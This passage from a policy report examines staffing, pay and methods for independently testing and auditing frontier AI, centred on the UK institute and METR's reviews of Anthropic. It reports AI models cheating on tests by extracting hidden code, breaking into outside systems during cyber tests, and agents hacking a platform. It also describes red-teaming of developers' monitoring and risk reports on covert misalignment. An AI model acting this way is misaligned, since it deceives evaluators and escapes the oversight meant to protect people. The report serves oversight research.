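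Without a certificate to rely on, employers have to test every applicant themselves. Candidates for the programme manager's job sent a CV and a short note, then went through a screening interview, a take-home exercise, and technical, behavioural and leadership interviews. A qualification could remove one or two of these stages if it kept up with the technology.

### How many people could do the work?

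Nobody has counted the people who could audit a frontier developer. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 UK government study that found 524 British firms selling AI assurance, meaning checks on whether AI systems work as they should, and employing more than 12,500 people. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, and most of the work probably involves ordinary business software. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit.

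The pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI systems is much smaller. *AI Safety Sector Faces Severe Talent Shortage Despite $500,000 Salaries*, an online news summary, reports that the evaluator METR has 35 staff and cannot recruit enough researchers even with salaries of up to $503,000.

Conflicts of interest shrink the pool of auditors further, since many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would inspect. Some of these companies are privately held, so former employees can't easily sell their shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding every shareholder would leave too few auditors, so they would bar only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit and make everyone else disclose theirs. If a long cooling-off period ruled out too many people, a recent employee could still work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical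 question. These compromises are reasonable while experts are scarce, but they would be hard to defend if an audit later missed something.

The shortage may not ease by itself. Peter Wallich says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that public institutions are adding safety staff and money more slowly than private companies are expanding AI research. Wallich is a former senior AI risk adviser at the UK institute and now works at the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit.

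### Pay

In summer 2026 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the civil service. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*, an undated advertisement for a non-technical job, offered £54,415. The AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, also undated, offered £81,000 to £117,800, so an experienced engineer could earn more than the senior manager in charge of recruitment.

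The institute adds a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. Its best-paid engineers have a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. The employer's pension contribution, 28.97%, applies only to the base salary, so the allowance nearly doubles their pay without adding to their pension.

The institute's maximum salary has risen by only about 7% in the nearly three years since it opened. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported salaries of £85,000 to £135,000 at the launch, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. Pay for specialists in AI safety and alignment rose by 45% over roughly the same period, according to a report by the payroll platform Rise that Pralle and colleagues cite. If the institute's maximum had risen as fast, it would now be about £196,000. Rise's figure is only a rough guide, because a payroll company has data only on the part of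 the market it serves.

METR's top salary is more than twice the UK institute's. METR is a non-profit that competes with AI companies for the same people, so the companies' best offers are probably at least as high, even before counting shares. The EU's AI Office pays less than the UK institute and has grown more slowly, though its other hiring problems make it hard to know how much of the slower growth is due to pay.

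Still, governments may not need to match the companies' pay. In a talk hosted by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software engineers, a speaker from another British government technology team said that many people would happily take a pay cut for interesting work if the job was still "economically viable". On this view, once pay is high enough, the mission matters more. The UK institute's growth to more than 100 technical staff supports this, but that figure leaves out people who turned the institute down, who may include the specialists it most needed.

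### Clearance and residence

The UK AI Security Institute can sponsor visas for its technical staff, according to its *Careers* page, but security vetting is harder for people from abroad. The page says standard security clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the deeper "developed vetting" at least ten. The two advertisements from summer 2026 are stricter, as both made the job conditional on security clearance and said applicants should normally have lived in the UK for five years.

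A researcher arriving from California could therefore qualify for a visa but not for some of the jobs. The problem is worst in cyber security and biological weapons, where much of the information about threats is secret. Wallich says lengthy and restrictive vetting can stop experts without a long history of UK residence from sharing what they know in classified settings. Officials who understand the threats may then be unable to discuss them with the researchers who understand the model.

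Governments have good reasons to vet people who will handle unreleased models and details of weapons. But not every job at the institute requires vetting, so the institute could hire newcomers for open research first and clear them for sensitive work later.

### Selection panels and promotion

Standard civil service selection is meant to be fair, but it can make rare technical skill hard to see. Wallich mentions name-blind recruitment and standardised panels. Hiding names protects candidates from prejudice, but it can hide a researcher's published work, which is often the best evidence of ability. A panel that asks everyone the same general questions may miss an applicant who is exceptionally good in one unusual area.

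The institute has adapted its hiring process. Technical applicants take coding tests or technical interviews, and even non-technical applicants do not have to answer in the rigid formats common elsewhere in the civil service. But according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the people the institute wants are used to starting work within a week of applying. A process with five or six stages will rarely be that quick.

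Wallich adds that rigid promotion structures frustrate existing staff. In many public bodies, staff have to manage people to earn more, which makes little sense for someone who is most useful running experiments. The institute's five technical pay levels partly address this, but it advertised only one salary at the highest level, so its most senior specialists may have little room for a rise.

### Who leaves, and where they go

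No institute publishes a turnover rate, so the evidence is limited to individual cases. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported that Nitarshan Rajkumar left in August 2024 after two years as a government adviser. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's former chief scientist, officially started in April 2024 and announced his departure about two years later. In *Reflections on AISI*, he calls it his favourite job so far and gives family reasons for returning to the San Francisco area, where he planned to start a non-profit.

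Governments worry most about testers leaving for the companies they test. A tester who moves could give the company inside knowledge of the tests, and one who hopes for a job there might go easy on it. In the UK, most of the people whose departures are best documented went to universities and non-profits instead. This is mildly reassuring, but junior engineers, who would know the tests best, can change jobs without any publicity.

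The rest of government also takes people from the institute. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Oliver Ilott had left to become an interim director general at DSIT. Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, while still the institute's chief technology officer. Both moves probably helped ministers understand AI, but they took experienced leaders away from testing. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes the director and chief strategy officer who joined a year later as longtime technology policy advisers. Their experience is useful but doesn't replace that of a technical leader.

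### Hiring outside open competition

The UK's most important remedy is a legal exception to the rule that civil service jobs go to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission enforces this rule and can allow exceptions. In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for help, and together they tried out "Class Approvals", which let a department appoint several people under agreed conditions without asking the Commission about each one. The conditions cover the type of job and the use of technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute has to report whom it has hired.

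The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at the institute, notified between April and October 2025. They included the heads of testing and alignment, several software and research engineers, and a chief information security officer. The appointments averaged about two a month, while the institute's technical staff grew by an average of nearly three a month between 2024 and 2026, so the institute seems to have made a large part of its senior hires through the exception. The true number may be higher, because the list omits people below a certain level of pay or seniority and names withheld for confidentiality.

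The Commission considered the trial a success, increased the number of exceptions the department could use, and extended the approach to other organisations. The Commission helped design the scheme, so it is not a neutral judge, and it has published no comparison with people hired in the usual way. Still, the new route is probably useful, given how many specialists the department has hired through it.

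The exception helps more with recruiting people than with keeping them. All 15 appointments were temporary and approved for 24 months, so the earliest would end in spring 2027 unless the institute found another way to retain people. A tester can spend much of the first year learning the systems and getting clearance, so the institute could lose people just as they became most useful.

### A German company that could pay more

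German rules generally prevent a body funded by the federal government from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. Pralle and colleagues suggest avoiding this by making Germany's new institute a federally owned limited company. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law allows SPRIND to decide for itself when it has compelling reasons to exceed the pay limit. SPRIND can also carry 30% of its annual federal funding over to later years, which would help an institute whose priorities change within months.

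The idea has support outside universities. Kira, a German non-profit that studies AI risks, has lobbied since March 2025 for a company modelled on SPRIND (Kira 2025). Bitkom, the digital industry association, also calls for a company exempt from the pay limit in its position paper *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026).

Even if the institute became a company, parliament would still have to grant the exemption. The institute would also still depend on ministers, because the government would be its only shareholder, appoint its director and be able to give it instructions. Pralle and colleagues give no figures on whether SPRIND recruited better after 2023, so the argument for the German proposal is plausible but not yet supported by results.

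Bitkom proposes setting aside at least €100 million for the institute's first two years but releasing it in stages, as the institute hires leading experts. The institute would first find a technical head of international standing, who would then choose the founding team. This would stop it from filling expensive posts with mediocre people. But a leading researcher might not want to join an institute whose budget depended on other experts joining later. The UK instead announced £100 million before it had a team.

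### Secondments, fellowships and training

Secondments can bring in people who don't want a permanent government job. The Commission's list also includes 12 lawyers whom Britain's competition regulator borrowed from law firms for five to eight months, and four professors who joined a Foreign Office research programme for two years. An AI safety institute could also borrow academics. Borrowing engineers from AI companies would be riskier, since they would still work for a company with an interest in the results. A six-month secondment is also short for a job that may require security clearance.

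Academics can also work part-time, as Yarin Gal did in London and the members of the EU's scientific panel do now. They can criticise a test's design, but their other duties make them a poor choice for a two-week test that starts whenever a company has a model ready.

Fellowships can train new specialists as well as move existing ones between jobs. Wallich manages the relaunch of the Astra Fellowship, which prepares people for AI safety research and helps employers find them. The fellowship could help the whole field, but its graduates can join AI companies just as easily as government, and Wallich gives no figures for how many go into government.

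Wallich and a colleague also developed training at the UK institute that has reached more than 400 civil servants. The course gives them a basic understanding of frontier AI, which will help them interpret test results but not run the tests themselves. That is still worthwhile, because officials can't make good use of an evaluation if they don't know what to ask about it.

### How much of the testing can AI do?

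AI can already do much of the routine work. Coding agents can write test software and draft new tasks, and other models can mark answers or search transcripts for suspicious behaviour. In its job advertisements, the UK institute encourages applicants who are willing to use such tools every day. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever they can, particularly for continuous checks on systems that developers keep changing. They also suggest that AI could summarise company records too sensitive for an auditor to read directly.

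Automation is least reliable when the model under test behaves unexpectedly. METR found that an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly cheated on complex tests by extracting hidden source code. An automated grader that checked only the final answer would have counted this as success. People therefore need to examine surprising scores and also read a sample of ordinary transcripts, because cheating that produces a plausible score won't attract attention.

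People also need to check a sample of the AI's marking, which was unreliable in the Network's joint tests. A model used to judge other models from the same developer may also share their blind spots. An institute can reduce this risk by using models from several companies to do the marking.

Some decisions are poorly suited to automation, including which harms matter, whether a simulated task resembles the real one, and whether the evidence is strong enough to tell a minister that a model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues also regard loosely structured red-teaming as essential, because a fixed procedure can miss new kinds of failure. A company will probably be more willing to discuss a bad release decision with a person bound by confidentiality than with a machine.

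AI also creates new work for auditors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a company's staff still understand research that AI has done for them. In the proposed pilot, two outside auditors would grade the staff's understanding separately, then compare their grades. If the auditors found no problems, the result would be ambiguous, because the staff might understand everything or the audit might be unable to detect gaps in their understanding.

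### How many people would it take to test every release?

A rough estimate needs six assumptions:

- **Releases:** 30 a year. Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai announced at least eight notable models between February and August 2026, a rate of about 14 a year. Other developers and major updates could double that.
- **Team:** 16 people for each model, with four each on cyber security, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and loss of control. Four is the number of experts in the anthrax session.
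- **Time:** two weeks for each model, the upper end of the UK institute's standard tier in 2024.
- **Working year:** 44 weeks of 37 hours, after roughly the leave, holidays and training days that the institute offers.
- **New tests:** 5,000 hours for each of the four subjects, twice a year. The institute said only that its first sets took "thousands" of hours, but tests go out of date quickly when models' cyber abilities double every few months.
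- **Support:** ten people for software, security and coordination.

Running the tests takes 30 × 16 × 2 = 960 person-weeks, or just under 22 person-years. Building them takes 4 × 2 × 5,000 = 40,000 hours, or just under 25 person-years. Including support, the total is about 56 person-years.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Assumption changed | Person-years needed |
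|---|---|
| None | 56 |
| 15 releases a year | 45 |
| 60 releases a year | 78 |
| One week for each model | 45 |
| Six weeks for each model | 100 |
| New tests once a year | 44 |
| New tests four times a year | 81 |
| AI halves the work of building and running tests | 33 |
| 15 releases, one week each, new tests once a year | 28 |
| 60 releases, six weeks each, new tests four times a year | 190 |

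The UK institute's first year leads to a similar estimate. It evaluated 16 models by November 2024. If it averaged 25 to 30 technical staff over the year, it used a little under two person-years per model, so 30 models would take about 50 person-years. The match is partly luck, because the institute was also setting itself up and had help from outside partners, and its early tests were probably simpler than today's.

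The time spent on each model affects the total work most. Giving every model six weeks adds 44 person-years, while halving the number of releases saves only 11, because the institute still has to build the tests. This is a good reason for the tiered approach that the UK institute piloted in 2024.

An annual average also understates how many testers the institute needs in busy periods. If three companies had models ready in the same fortnight, it would need 48 testers at once, nearly its whole staff of 56. It could ask the companies to wait, but it could not force them to without legal powers.

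None of this includes audits. The pilot of comprehension audits would take about 1,000 auditor hours, or 0.6 of a person-year, for one subject at one company. Auditing ten developers once a year on five subjects of that size, such as information security, release decisions and the internal use of unreleased models, would take another 31 person-years, or 61 if auditors did it twice a year. Testing and yearly audits together would need about 87 people, which is most of the UK institute's technical staff, and would leave few for research.

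## Can private and non-profit auditors supply the missing capacity?

Private and non-profit organisations could supply some of the missing capacity. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has come closer to auditing a frontier developer than any government institute is known to have. But it has only about 35 staff, and companies largely decide what it may see and publish.

### Who assesses frontier models outside government

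Many organisations test AI models, but few get more access than a paying customer. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that only a few evaluators had early or privileged access to frontier models. METR and Apollo Research are among them. Apollo's staff numbers and funding are unconfirmed.

Other organisations may join them. Brundage's co-authors include people from the non-profits Transluce and SaferAI, from UL Solutions, a long-established product-testing company, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed a standard for insuring AI systems. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed each other's systems. Rival developers know where to look for problems, but they are hardly independent.

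METR publishes a lot about its own work, so its capacity is easier to judge. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is roughly seven times the US centre's annual budget, though METR may spend the money over several years. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its latest assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

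Between October 2025 and November 2026 METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2026 it also evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and tried to defeat the systems both companies use to monitor their AI agents for misbehaviour. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses. At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had similar success in the same time. Some useful outside checks therefore need only one or two people, if the company gives them access.

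### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Higher levels take more time and money because the auditor verifies more claims directly and examines more of the company.

AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) was the highest level anyone had achieved at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally, and count METR's October 2025 review of an Anthropic report among the first examples. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the company shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other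 material. METR could therefore judge whether the full evidence supported the argument, but it relied on Anthropic to supply that evidence honestly. It acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information than at AAL-1, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company. Suppose a developer has promised to tighten its security once a model can find serious software flaws unaided. At AAL-1, an auditor could read the company's account of its hacking test and judge whether the conclusion followed. At AAL-2, the auditor would also want the records behind that account and interviews with the people who approved the release. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

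At AAL-3, the auditor accepts even fewer of the company's assumptions and examines the full range of its systems, procedures and risks. In the same example, the auditor might look for other models inside the company that had become equally good at hacking without anyone reporting it.

AAL-4 is meant to let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. This is much harder than finding honest mistakes, because a deceptive company could hide a model or hand over edited logs.

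Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They want companies, governments and philanthropists to fund research on the necessary tools, and the leading developers to join early pilots.

One of Anthropic's own investigations illustrates the difficulty. In July 2026 the company disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in. Staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

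Anthropic had full access to its own records and still overlooked a break-in. An outside auditor who wanted to certify that nothing had been missed would have to search at least as widely. No team could read 9.2 million transcripts, so the auditor would have to leave most of the reading to an AI model, possibly one made by the company under audit. Anthropic found the fourth break-in because it was preparing to show its records to someone else, which is good evidence for more modest outside checks.

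### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of October 2026 looks like AAL-1 work. It examined Anthropic's second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on 14 August that covers February to July 2026. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the worry is that it could do catastrophic harm while people trust it with important work.

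Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) defends the rating with eight claims:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is present all the time and that nobody has noticed.
- Unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm.
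- Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from misalignment that appears only in some situations.
- Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed misalignment that is present all the time.
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
- There is little risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned.

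Anthropic is much less confident in its safeguards against constant, hidden misalignment than in its other defences. Its case on that danger depends heavily on such misalignment being rare and on models being bad at acting covertly. The company also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

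Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. After hearing from the company, the reviewers made small changes to wording and methodology but did not change their conclusions.

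Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. This reassurance weakens each time the company releases a more capable model.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. The internal version contained examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

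That last finding is a strong argument for letting outsiders see non-public material, because readers of the public version would have overrated the monitoring. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR publish the criticism. But a veto makes a collection of published reviews hard to interpret, because readers would probably never hear of a worse review that a company had blocked.

The review falls well short of a full audit. The reviewers could check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they did not compare that evidence with the company's records or interview the people who produced it.

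### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much more access for its next assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny puts their combined effort at that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models improve faster, the company has less time to work out whether each one is safe.

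METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Growth in scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

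This access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the public Risk Report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. The public wording was defensible, but it did not show how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

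The speed of research affects Anthropic's own safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An audit should answer this kind of question because it compares a company's behaviour with a standard the company set for itself.

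Readers can check little of this themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern when the subject is speeding up AI research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

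METR could publish everything it wrote about the one document it saw in October, but in November, after seeing far more, it had to leave out much of what had persuaded it. Companies will probably always want more redactions when they share more, so deeper audits may require readers to trust the auditor more.

### What has improved since 2025

At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had only black-box access, though a few government institutes had seen internal documents or the reasoning that models write out before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR had greater access, working with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents used inside those companies. But Charnock and colleagues found that other evaluators often still got much less access in 2026.

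The rigour of outside assessments varied widely in 2025. Benchmarks were often of poor quality or had leaked into training data, and red-teaming results depended on the testers' skill. Companies and evaluators rarely published detailed accounts of how the harms they were testing for might occur. Anthropic now publishes one for misalignment, which gives critics specific claims to challenge.

METR's reviews have also led to changes in the work under review. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of automating research and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. It had already reviewed two successive versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, March 2026). A review that leads to a better argument is useful, but the reviewer risks judging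 work they helped improve.

Reporting on outside evaluations was sparse. Companies sometimes mentioned evaluators without naming them, and contracts usually stayed confidential. METR's recent reviews open with a statement of what the company could redact and whether it did. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code, for its investigation of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

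Evaluators' independence has improved least. In 2025 they relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. METR's new funding makes it less likely to need developers' money, but it still needs their permission for access.

Anthropic has promised to make this permission more lasting. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He committed Anthropic to doing this immediately, whether or not others followed. Brundage and colleagues also found that most assessments were snapshots of systems that companies kept changing, a weakness that continuous access would address if it works.

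### Private auditors under public supervision

Brundage and colleagues want private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, to do most of the auditing while governments supervise them. They argue that most governments find it hard to recruit and keep enough experts, and the pay gap between METR and the UK institute supports this. They also expect private auditors to adapt faster when developers change how they build models.

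The other main argument for private auditors is that government auditing would concentrate too much power in one institution. Governments will already regulate AI companies, enforce the law against them and decide how to use AI for national security. A government that also did the auditing might want to hide a problem in a model its own armed forces used, for example, or to punish a company that had criticised it. Private auditors would have different incentives and would probably make different mistakes.

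Widespread auditing could also help people outside the AI companies. A hospital or bank could rely on a shared assessment of a frontier model instead of doing its own, and insurers could use audits to set prices. An auditor with several clients could notice that one company had solved a problem that another still had. Careful developers could prove that they were careful, whereas at present a careless rival can make the same claims while spending less. These benefits depend on most developers taking part, because audits cost money and a company that refused them would have an advantage over those that paid.

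The argument is convincing for information security, internal monitoring and release decisions, where an auditor mainly needs technical skill and access. It is weaker for biological weapons and state hacking, because governments are unlikely to share their secret information about those threats with many private firms. Private auditors also lack the EU AI Office's legal power to demand documents. They could therefore take on some of the institutes' work, but couldn't replace them.

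### Who can dismiss the auditor?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

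The concern about METR's close ties is fair, but they do not seem to have stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. METR told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate and that the company may have crossed its own warning threshold, and it published both findings. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor over an unfavorable report, Anthropic could end METR's access.

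Commercial auditors would also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when an auditor earns most of its income from a few large clients. There are fewer frontier developers than large listed companies. If an audit firm earned all its income in equal shares from ten developers, losing one would cost it a tenth of that income. A firm with only two or three such clients might not survive losing one over an honest report.

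Auditors can also be a security risk. METR reported two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. But a small non-profit that holds confidential material from several leading developers is an obvious target, and a serious leak would give every company a reason to share less.

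Outside testers can also create new risks for the developer. All four of Claude's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A supervisor would therefore have to check how safely private evaluators run their tests as well as how accurate their conclusions are.

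Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, has a different objection. She thinks people are talking about verification and auditing too soon, at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are mostly too general to prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate important questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other researchers could then judge the quality of an evaluator's work, so a company would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

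Cotra is probably right about loss of control, but her argument applies less to companies' promises about their own conduct. An auditor can check whether a company ran a test before a release, told its board the result or restricted access to a model's weights, even if nobody agrees how dangerous the model is. Her remedy also depends on companies agreeing to publish the evidence, and six weeks after she wrote, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence on Anthropic.

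### Supervising and paying the auditors

To address these problems, Brundage and colleagues mainly propose the supervisory body described earlier, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the US. It could discipline negligent auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. They also want companies, investors, insurers and philanthropists to pay for independent, published studies of how many audits take place and how good they are.

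They would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would standardise the terms on which companies hire them, so that a developer could not shop around for a less demanding auditor. Auditors who followed good practice would get legal protection for work done in good faith. Without it, a researcher who found a flaw by breaking a company's terms of use might be afraid to report it.

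Accreditation would help customers tell a serious auditor from a bad one, but a fixed checklist could do harm. Developers would soon learn to pass it, and it would miss new kinds of failure. A strict qualification would also reduce the number of auditors at first, just when demand was growing. This is a good reason to have several tiers of accreditation, so that a firm could qualify to check information security before it had the staff to judge a biological weapons test.

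None of these measures would stop a developer from refusing to be audited. A supervisor with the power to punish weak auditors still can't protect a strict one from losing access unless the company needs an audit to sell its models, get insurance or comply with the law.

Payment is the least developed part of the proposal. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which the supervisor could use to appoint each developer's auditor. The auditor would then have little reason to please the company, although developers might lobby to keep the levy small. Insurers could also pay for audits, and would have a strong reason to want accurate results because they would lose money if an auditor missed something. But some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether, so they cannot yet support much auditing.

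Donations have worked well for METR because they let it criticise a company without losing a fee. They would be an unreliable way to fund a permanent system, since donors can change their priorities, and a donor with shares in an AI company would reintroduce the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues also consider having philanthropists and governments fund research into better audit methods, which seems better suited to temporary money.

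### Which laws call for outside audits?

The main laws on frontier AI encourage outside assessment more than they require it. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. New York's RAISE Act also sets safety rules for frontier developers, but whether it goes further is unconfirmed. The EU's Code of Practice generally calls for outside evaluation of models with systemic risks, but it is voluntary.

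Laws also give auditors a standard to check companies against. Brundage and colleagues compared how far different rules cover the four types of risk they want audits to include.

| Type of risk | Developers' own policies | California and New York laws | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour by AI systems | Partly covered | Partly covered | Fully covered |
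| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Social harms, such as emotional dependence on AI | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

An auditor would have a clear standard for checking a company's information security almost anywhere, but the two state laws set no standard for emotional dependence, and the standards elsewhere are only partial. A company could pass an audit against the state laws while causing serious harm of a kind they don't mention, so a published result needs to specify which rules the auditor used.

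Governments could create demand for audits without a general law. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits when public bodies buy AI systems, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also want governments to settle quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. Insurers would then have reason to ask for an audit before agreeing a price. These measures might work faster than legislation, but they would least affect developers that don't sell to governments.

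### Are there enough auditors?

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, or just over 0.6 of a person-year. The proposed pilot of comprehension audits would take almost the same amount of work for one subject at one company. At METR's rate, auditing ten developers on five subjects each would take about 32 person-years of work every year.

METR could not do this alone, because its 35 or so staff include managers, and it also tests models before release, investigates incidents and does research. Three or four organisations of its size could probably share the work while keeping up other research, but METR is the only one confirmed to have both the staff and the access. The estimate is also based on work that relied heavily on the company's own data. Audits at AAL-3 would take longer, and it is unclear whether anyone could do them.

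Money is a smaller obstacle. If each auditor costs $400,000 a year including overheads, 32 person-years would cost about $13 million. METR's new commitments would cover that for five years, and the leading developers could easily pay it themselves.

Lighter reviews need far fewer people. Every year, existing evaluators could spend three weeks attacking the monitoring at each of ten developers, or critically review each developer's internal risk report. If governments required audits soon, they would do better to start at AAL-1 for everyone and reserve AAL-2 for the few leading companies, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. A law that immediately required more would probably lead to long waiting lists or superficial audits.

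Private auditors also recruit from the same small group of people as the government institutes. If METR used its new money to hire twenty testers from the UK institute, the number of people able to check frontier models would not change. Capacity grows only if the new organisations train people or hire them from the developers. Few evaluators are large enough to spare experienced staff for teaching.

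## How long did other industries take to build independent inspection?

In five earlier cases, inspectors started work within two years of the law that required them. But it took about three decades to build enough capacity to inspect aviation and medicines properly, and probably more than three years for American audit firms. In Europe, inspection of medical devices and online platforms is still inadequate.

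The table shows the same two intervals for each case. No authority ever announced that its capacity had become adequate, so the last column shows the test this report uses for adequacy.

| Case | From law to first inspection | From first inspection to adequate capacity | Test of "adequate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company audit (US) | 11 months (July 2002 to June 2003) | 18 months for the largest firms, probably at least 3½ years for the rest | Inspecting every audit firm as often as the law requires |
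| Medical devices (EU) | 20 months (May 2017 to January 2019), to the first approved inspection body | Not reached four years later | Certifying existing devices before their old certificates expire |
| Online platforms (EU) | 21 months (November 2022 to August 2024) | Almost immediate for coverage, not reached for depth after two rounds | Auditing every service each year, including its algorithms |
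| Aviation (US) | 10 months (May 1926 to March 1927) | About 31 years | One independent agency in charge of air safety rules |
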